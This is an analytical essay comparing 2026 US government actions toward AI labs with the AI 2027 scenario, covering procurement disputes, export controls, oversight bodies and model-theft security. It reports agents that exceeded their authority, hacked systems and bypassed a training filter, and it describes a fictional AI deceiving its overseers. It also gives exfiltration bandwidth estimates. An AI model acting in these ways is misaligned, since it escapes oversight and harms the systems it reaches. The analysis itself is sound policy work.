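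Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology at once. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation with a six-month transition period, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). The measures that followed did not include a DPA order.

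On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk in Pentagon systems. Anthropic received notice by email the following day. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, or by early September. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The formal order was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thought that carrying out the announcement as written would have amounted to "corporate murder". He considered the formal version illegal too, but not very disruptive. In the invented game at the start of this reference, a move either succeeds or fails. Few exercises have a rule for what happened here, where the government announced one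 measure and carried out a weaker one.

The Pentagon also struggled to do without Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support American operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described Anthropic's Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. He said the whole government was handling it.

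Representative Sam Liccardo proposed amending the Defense Production Act to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that object to certain uses of their technology, but a House committee rejected the amendment in March, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco it challenged the designation under a defence procurement law, and in Washington it challenged the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

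Anthropic won the San Francisco case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the procurement law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also ruled that the designation violated the First Amendment, because officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but blocks the wider campaign to make other agencies cut ties and military contractors end even unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The government said it would appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

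The government won the Washington case on 25 September, when a panel of the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by 2 votes to 1. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought only its conduct mattered under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she believed the Act requires malicious intent.

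The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. The majority asked only whether this fear was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

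Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude almost any of them if it reasonably feared that the refusals would interfere with its work. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

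On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. These are the latest known developments in the litigation, so the Washington designation stands going into December 2026.

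Endrias and Rozenshtein expected the designation to fall quickly. They were right about one statute but, so far, wrong about the other. Even legal experts who know the statutes well can misjudge an untested power, which is a reason for caution about the DPA too.

Together with Youngstown, the two rulings suggest that courts give a president much more freedom in choosing suppliers than in taking their property. The judges took nearly six months to decide the San Francisco case and nearly seven to decide the Washington case. In AI 2027, the crisis takes less time than that, from the whistleblower's leak to the merger. A company in such a crisis would need an emergency order suspending the government's action, because a final victory could come too late to matter.

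### What the exclusion did to the company

Anthropic lost its military contracts because of the decision, Al Jazeera reported. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain, or for the purposes that Anthropic refuses to allow. His wording does not rule out other uses. The Washington ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using the company's products.

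Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. No court has confirmed that estimate, but it shows why the label was a stronger threat than cancelling a $200 million contract. Contractors that work for both the Pentagon and private customers may prefer a single AI system for all their work, and the label gives them a reason to choose a competitor's.

Even so, the pressure did not change Anthropic's terms or stop its growth. Its initial public offering in November raised $81.3 billion, the most by any company up to then. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Intelligence Rising, where companies became harder to influence as they grew richer. A small start-up that relied on military contracts might have given in within the three days.

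A threat against one company can also influence others. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth only needed to make his threat credible enough to change behaviour, not to win in court. Other companies had moved towards the Pentagon's terms before the ultimatum, so it did not cause that move, but the punishment gives them a reason not to reverse it. Counting formal orders therefore understates how much compulsion affects the labs.

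### Why Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Late on Friday 12 June it disabled both models for all customers after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar it from giving any foreign national access, Fortune (2026) reported. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not directly require a complete shutdown, but EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone.

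The government therefore caused the suspension. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cyber tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic restored customer access on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

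The Pentagon had tried for months to change Anthropic's terms and failed, while the Commerce Department took two of the company's models off the market in an evening. Export controls worked faster because they already apply to private companies and don't require a finding that the company has done anything wrong. They can also divide a lab's staff, because an order that bars foreign nationals can stop researchers from using the system they built. This causes some of the same disruption as the security clearances in AI 2027, without any new contract.

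Scenarios and exercises seldom show the US government using export controls against an American lab. AI 2027 presents them as a way to keep chips from China. A future exercise could let the US team use export controls against an American lab, to test whether players would still want to use the Defense Production Act.

### The fear of a government monopoly

Also in June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned of a government monopoly. The Fable 5 order suggests one way to create a monopoly on advanced AI without buying a lab. Suppose the Commerce Department had cited the cyber abilities of Anthropic's best model to bar all private customers from using it, but had let the Pentagon and intelligence agencies continue. Anthropic's shareholders would still own the company, but the model would in effect belong to the state. Youngstown would do little to help the shareholders, because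 the government would be relying on a licensing law and would not have taken possession of anything.

The opposing view starts from the danger of the systems. Aschenbrenner would rather trust superintelligence to the courts, Congress and the armed forces than to any chief executive. The Pentagon also complains, more immediately, that a military cannot safely depend on a supplier who may decide in the middle of an operation that its product should not help. The majority in Washington accepted this argument.

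Anthropic accepts part of this argument too. In response to the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process could stop a dangerous release without leading to a monopoly if the officials who judge safety are independent of those who want to use the model. In June the government gave Anthropic little technical explanation, and in the winter it acted as both an unhappy customer and a security authority. This gives some weight to Ball's concern, although access to Fable 5 returned within weeks and the government did not keep the model for itself.

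Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI, because neither the Pentagon nor a company should decide them alone. The Congressional Research Service set out several options for Congress in a 31 July report, according to MeriTalk.

### A lab's lead or its refusal

In both cases, the government used its control over purchases and exports and did not try to take ownership of Anthropic or a seat in its management. This fits the forecasting workshop's low estimates for legal compulsion (3 per cent) and nationalisation (4 per cent), though those estimates were for a much more advanced system. It also fits Cheng and Katzke's expectation that controls would build up one at a time. Anthropic was threatened with the DPA, but the Trump administration's actual uses of the Act in 2026 included financial support for natural gas and oil.

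The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its terms. Michael also said in November that the company was a risk because it did not want "to do the things that we need them to do". Other labs with powerful models accepted the terms and were not labeled risks. The Fable 5 order was different because it did not follow a refusal, and officials were reacting to what the model might help people do. That is closer to AI 2027, where the hacking ability of OpenBrain's systems first alarms the White House. But nobody in government claimed in either case that Anthropic's lead over other labs was itself the problem, though such a lead is the usual reason for a takeover in the scenarios.

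Two disputes with the same company, under the same president, cannot establish a general rule. The events of 2026 are good evidence of how a government treats a lab it can replace, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a lab it cannot do without. If Anthropic would not accept "any lawful use", the Pentagon could turn to xAI or another lab, so it lost relatively little by excluding the company. A government that faced OpenBrain with no close competitor could not punish it this way without losing the best system, and might then decide that it had to compel the lab to cooperate. The Pentagon's use of Claude in the Iran war, even after the talks had collapsed, is a small sign of such dependence.

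## Partnership and oversight: what governments and labs agreed in 2025 and 2026

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, other parts of the US government were making agreements with Anthropic and its competitors. These agreements are the closest real equivalents to the partnerships RAND's players asked for and to the Oversight Committee in AI 2027.

Four questions help compare these agreements with the committee in AI 2027: who sits on the body, what its members can see, what they can stop, and what happens if a lab refuses. The committee consists of company leaders and officials, who see what OpenBrain's staff show them and can end the company's internal use of a system. AI 2027 does not show what a refusal would lead to, because OpenBrain accepts the committee in a contract.

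### Voluntary testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with their developers. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which appears in AI 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the institute in 2024, and the Trump administration has since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

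CAISI staff run the tests, and specialists from other agencies can join them. The tests focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers often hand over versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which lets evaluators check whether a model can write cyberattack code that the public version refuses to write.

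The government used to depend more on the labs' explanations. A former federal official, quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, recalled "a lot of hand holding" by the companies in earlier evaluations, but said the government now felt ready to take a model and test it alone. Independent testing would be an improvement on the committee in AI 2027, which hears only from people who work for OpenBrain.

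However, tests of dangerous abilities would not have settled the committee's main question, which was whether Agent-4 was working against the company. A model that hides its aims can still show its true ability on a hacking test. The tests would have confirmed that Agent-4 was a superb hacker, which OpenBrain already knew.

CAISI cannot block a release under these agreements, and a lab can decline to take part.

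### The fight over the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. This sped up the White House's work on a formal review of new models. An early draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May, the draft made the review voluntary but still gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release, while technology companies wanted 14 days.

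Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that the night before, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, began to worry that officials could later make the voluntary review compulsory. He reportedly called Trump the next morning, surprising White House staff who thought he supported the order. Trump cancelled the signing, saying that he disliked parts of the order and that it might hurt American companies in the race with China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied him by phone. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, both said the calls took place only after Trump had decided.

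AI 2027 has a similar episode, in which technology leaders persuade the President not to nationalise OpenBrain. Trump hesitated over a much weaker measure, a draft that already ruled out any licensing requirement. This supports AI 2027's assumption that a president may listen to the technology industry before his own staff. But in both cases the advisers weakened the measure and did not stop it. AI 2027's President adds security requirements to a contract, and Trump signed a 30-day version of the review on 2 June.

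The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this process:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
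4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems before the public gets the model.

Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public a month later. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, 30 days before the banks. If the lab uses the model only for its own research, there is no release date, so the 30-day period never starts. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, but is not required to.

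In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses this gap to deny Britain's AI institute access to its best systems. The gap matters most when a leading lab's AI systems do much of its research, because the lab may gain more from keeping its best model to itself than from selling it.

Officials also cannot use the order to stop a release. If they found a serious problem on the twentieth day, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but they would have to use another law to compel it. The Commerce Department did this ten days after Trump signed the order, when it used export controls against Fable 5. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues for remedies between those extremes and proposes that Congress create a review agency with emergency powers and protections against capture by the industry.

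A lab can refuse the review without breaking any rule, but *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that participation may become almost compulsory in practice, because a lab that stays out risks official suspicion and damage to its reputation. Officials can also pressure labs through the joint choice of partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use this joint choice against companies it was in conflict with. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives labs good reason to take that warning seriously.

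### A secret framework

Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. The order directed them to design it with AI developers, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details shortly before the White House was due to brief them on 4 August. The framework looks more like a government offer than a negotiated partnership, though the labs may have influenced it through their existing testing agreements, which people expected it to resemble.

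The framework was still secret in September. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or reveal whether a lab took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

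Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it has reason to keep private, and that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe. This justifies keeping test questions and newly found weaknesses secret, but it is a poor reason to hide which labs took part. Congress and the public cannot tell whether a voluntary system works if they do not know who volunteers.

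### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the accord to AI far beyond human ability. The Associated Press headlined its report that month *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

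Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It must also make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks it again.
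- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers more than the June order, which deals with cyber abilities and applies only when a lab is preparing a release. The accord would have covered Agent-4 while OpenBrain was still using it in-house. OpenBrain's safety team found good evidence against Agent-4 but could only appeal to the company's leaders. Under the accord, the team could have taken that evidence to independent directors. But the directors would have heard the same warning that China was two months behind, and might have reached the same decision as the committee in the race ending.

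No government officials sit on these board committees. Unlike the government's testers, a board can dismiss the chief executive or order management to stop using a model. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose a great deal of money if the company stops. Each company has its own committee, so nobody has a view of all the labs.

The accord also does not specify how auditors should test, and the government does not appoint them. Two labs could both pass even if one audit was much more thorough than the other. The signatories have promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards. A common body could do this more reliably, and the administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of leading AI companies. Progress on the draft stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Vinh Nguyen,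 formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also depend on cooperation with the government.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal penalties. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. The accord's main parts were not yet due in early December, so it is too early to judge whether it changes what a lab does.

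### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report to the President, so its recommendations are due in February 2027.

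Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice-chairs named in the reported charter: the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The reported list includes no current lab executives. Hegseth and Michael were both prominent in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so some of the people who will advise on rules for the labs also want to use the labs' models on their own terms.

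The Force can recommend measures but has no reported power to inspect a lab or stop a model. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biological threats, the water supply, civil liberties and the possible harm from excessive regulation. It will also consider whether labs should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards to the government. By mid-October it was already telling labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

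The Justice Department has since created its own task force, which will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate AI investigations and lawsuits across the department. Prosecutors can pursue a company that has broken the law, but usually only after the harm has happened. Their involvement gives a lab some reason to listen to Clayton's group, which cannot punish anyone itself.

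Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. AI 2027's committee has a similar weakness because it rests on a contract rather than a statute. A later president could dissolve either body.

### How they compare with AI 2027's committee

| Arrangement | Who sits on it | What it can see | What it can stop | If a lab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
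| AI 2027's Oversight Committee | Company leaders and several officials | What OpenBrain's staff, and later its AI systems, show it | Internal use of a system | Not shown, because OpenBrain agrees |
| CAISI testing | Government evaluators | Models that labs submit, often without safeguards | Nothing | No penalty |
| June 2026 review | The NSA and other agencies | Highly capable models for up to 30 days before release | Nothing | No formal penalty, but possible suspicion |
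| White House accord | Each company's independent directors | Reports from staff and outside auditors | Whatever the board can order | No legal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials, with a few outsiders | What agencies and labs tell it | Nothing | No penalty of its own |

None of these arrangements gives an official a vote on how a lab uses its own systems, the main power of AI 2027's committee. AI 2027 also gives one group the power both to examine a model and to stop it. Under the real arrangements, government testers can only examine it, and the directors who can stop it may depend on an auditor the company chose.

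Dividing oversight among several bodies makes deception harder. In AI 2027, Agent-5 keeps control by managing what a single committee sees. Under the real arrangements, it would have to deceive federal evaluators, an outside auditor and a board, who may use different tests. But each would have to persuade somebody else to act on a warning, and there might be no time for that if events moved as fast as they do in the last months of AI 2027.

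AI 2027 seems right about what prompts oversight. In the scenario, the government creates the oversight committee after a leak and a public outcry, and the real government acted after the alarm over Mythos and a summer of incidents. But the scenario's committee is much stronger than anything that followed in 2026. A worse incident could change that, but so far the government has asked the labs for information and promises and let them make their own decisions.

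### Whether officials learn in time

Officials with the power to stop a model still need to be told when something goes wrong. In September 2026, Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (September 2026) that OpenAI was late to notify the Australian government.

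The American arrangements do little for a country in Australia's position. The June order gives early access to the US government and the partners it helps to choose, while the accord sends reports to a company's own directors. An AI agent can reach computers in any country, but a foreign government may have no agreement that requires the lab to notify it. AI 2027 depicts America's allies in a similar position, learning about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

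Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to the New York Times. The applications did little damage. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton used the case to explain why his group is considering mandatory reporting. He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website.

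Officials heard about the problem with Fable 5 from another company. According to Rasser, Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. The Commerce Department sent its order within about a day. Informal contacts were fast, but they favour companies that can reach a cabinet member, and a competitor could use them to harm a rival. Rasser notes that it is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

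A legal duty to report would help when a lab knows about an incident and delays telling the government, but not when the lab has noticed nothing. In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain could obey such a law and still tell officials that all was well, because Agent-5 controls what the staff see. To find incidents that a lab has missed, officials need access to its systems before anyone has reported an incident. CAISI and the June review provide some of this access, but only for the models that labs submit.

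### When labs stop themselves

No team in Intelligence Rising put off deploying transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns. Real labs did stop some of their work in 2026:

- OpenAI paused training intended to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
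- Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
- In September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).
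- OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions cost real money, which players in a game don't have to risk. They show that a lab in a race can stop on its own. OpenAI's September pause is especially relevant to AI 2027. The company stopped training and some other work with its most capable models. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team asks its leaders to take a similar step, and they hesitate.

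These pauses are still weak evidence about what a lab would do when it is close to building a decisive system. The companies stopped after their agents had visibly misbehaved, whereas OpenBrain's leaders have only indirect signs of a problem. A chief executive can justify a pause after a break-in by pointing to the damage, but investors, staff and officials may see nothing wrong if the only reason is an odd test result.

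Waiting also sets a lab back further as AI speeds up research. A lab that stops training for two weeks normally loses about two weeks of progress. In AI 2027, Agent-4 at first improves AI algorithms at about 50 times the ordinary human pace, so a two-week stop would give up progress that would take humans about 1.9 years. If a competitor with a similar system were two weeks behind, the lab could lose its whole lead.

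In an ordinary year, a lab can also expect to recover from a short pause, because it keeps selling its earlier models and has another chance to catch up with its next release. In an endgame, the leaders may believe that whoever deploys first will keep the advantage for good, and that they could never make up a lost month. The last round of an Intelligence Rising game exaggerates this pressure. In the 2026 pauses, by contrast, the companies expected to be competing again within weeks or months.

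OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence, since it gave up a planned product without promising a date for its return. But a model that exceeds its authority could also have brought lawsuits and angry customers, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it. A better test would be whether a lab would stop for months because of ambiguous evidence while a close competitor kept working and its AI systems were doing most of the research.

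Employees may make such a decision easier. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff protest to protect their chief executive from the government. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, according to CBS News. Each leading lab would lose less if they all paused together, but the pause would also have to include Chinese companies.

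### Talking to China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Axios described the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

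This is some evidence against scenarios in which the US government refuses to talk at all. The incident channel also resembles the back channel that RAND's players wanted in Robot Insurgency. Either government could at least use such a channel to say it had lost control of a system before the other treated that system's attack as an act of war.

In AI 2027's race ending, the President refuses a bigger concession than dialogue, a treaty to pause AI development while America is ahead. In the slowdown ending, diplomats discuss a pause but don't agree on one, and the two countries conclude a treaty only months later, after their AI systems have negotiated it. Dialogue is therefore compatible with both endings. In December, Trump still rejected the idea of slowing AI development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The two governments have agreed to discuss accidents,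 which they can do without either giving up its position in the race.

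## Espionage: how easily a leading lab's models could be stolen

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2, and the White House then tightens security at OpenBrain. Theft is also common in Intelligence Rising, though the rules encourage it. Both assume that a rival state would steal the leading lab's work and that the theft would lead the lab's government to take more control of the lab. These two claims need separate evidence.

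### Weights, secrets and behaviour

A thief who copies a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model immediately, without whatever safeguards the lab has built around it.

Research secrets are the methods that make models better, such as a training technique that needs half the computing power. They are harder to protect than weights, according to the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Weights are a file, while a secret may be in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it. A thief with the secret still has to train a model, which takes chips, time and skilled staff.

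A competitor can also copy a model's behaviour without breaking into the lab's systems, by sending the model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Developers call this distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate and widely used method, because labs distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Labs object when a competitor distils their models without permission.

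Outsiders can distill a model only if they can use it. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, so China cannot distill it and has to steal either the weights or the methods used to produce them.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels, each by the attacker that a lab's defences should withstand. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027 by one of its authors, summarises them:

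| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies on an ordinary operation | Up to $10 million | A year |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

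States carry out more than 100 level 4 operations every year, each with a team of about 100 people. A level 5 operation might have 1,000. A lab close to decisive AI would be a top priority for any rival state, so the scenarios are about level 5 operations.

The standard is expensive to meet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the top level into detailed requirements for data centres, claims only that such defences "could plausibly" stop the most capable states. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a national effort to meet the standard.

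Some security specialists think trying to protect model weights is pointless, because an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. Brundage takes this view seriously in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, the same figure RAND gives for a level 5 operation. But he argues that protection is sometimes worth the cost, and that weights are good things to protect.

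### How long three terabytes takes to leave

One reason to agree with Brundage about weights is that they are large. Agent-2's weights take up about 3 terabytes, or 24 trillion bits. The time needed to send them out of a data centre is the size of the file divided by the speed available to the thief:

| Speed available to the thief | Time to send 3 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 40 minutes |
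| 100 megabits a second | Nearly 3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 28 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 278 days, or about 9 months |

A lab that limits outgoing data can therefore stretch a theft from under an hour to months. That gives staff longer to notice it, and the lab may have replaced the model by the time the thief has a full copy. Dean counts a lab as reaching a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of holding off the matching attacker for two months. For a 3-terabyte file, that means keeping the thief below about 4.6 megabits a second, roughly the speed needed to stream a film in high definition.

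The limit is harder to impose on a model with many customers. Suppose a lab has a million customers online, each receiving 50 characters of text a second. The lab then sends out about 400 megabits a second, enough to carry the weights in 17 hours if a thief could use all of it. The lab cannot simply cut this traffic, so it has to make sure that only answers get through. A model that only the lab's own staff use needs much less outgoing data, which helps a company as secretive as OpenBrain.

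The defence is weaker for smaller models, since a 500-gigabyte file could be stolen in 10 days at 4.6 megabits a second. It also protects only the copies inside the data centre. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected labs to do this less often over time.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect research secrets. A kilobyte of text, about a long paragraph, takes less than a hundredth of a second to send at 1 megabit a second. Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a millionth of the capacity needed to steal weights, but his figures of 1 kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights imply a ratio of 2 billion.

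### AI 2027's security forecast

Dean rates labs' security separately for model weights and for secrets. He puts OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights in December 2024, mainly because around 1,000 employees had access to the weights in their daily work, and thinks Google might have been at level 3. He expects American labs to reach level 3 in 2026 by restricting the fast connections out of their data centres. In the scenario, China still steals the leading model in early 2027, because level 3 is not meant to stop theft by a state.

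After the theft, OpenBrain moves to level 4. Getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months, even with AI systems that are better at security than any human and the government treating the work as a top priority. China reaches level 5 a few months before the United States because it has already gathered its researchers and computers in one place.

A lab's secrets are easier to steal than its models. Dean considers the 10 most useful kilobytes of information a lab produces in a month, about four pages of text, and counts the defence as a failure if more than a tenth gets out. He thinks even a fairly amateur attempt, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might have worked in 2025. He expects around 2,000 employees of the leading lab to have access to such information through 2026. He assumes that about 0.5 per cent of people with access are spies or under pressure from a foreign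 state, with a peak of 1 per cent, which would be 20 people.

His assumption also shows why OpenBrain cuts access so sharply. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of working for a foreign state, a group of 200 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one spy, and a group of 100 has about a 39 per cent chance. Both chances are too high for a lab that has to keep out every spy, and a lab can make cuts this deep only once AI systems do most of the research.

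The forecast draws on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, where participants largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, but they also know more about the defences. As of December 2026, the date AI 2027 gives for the theft is still a few months away.

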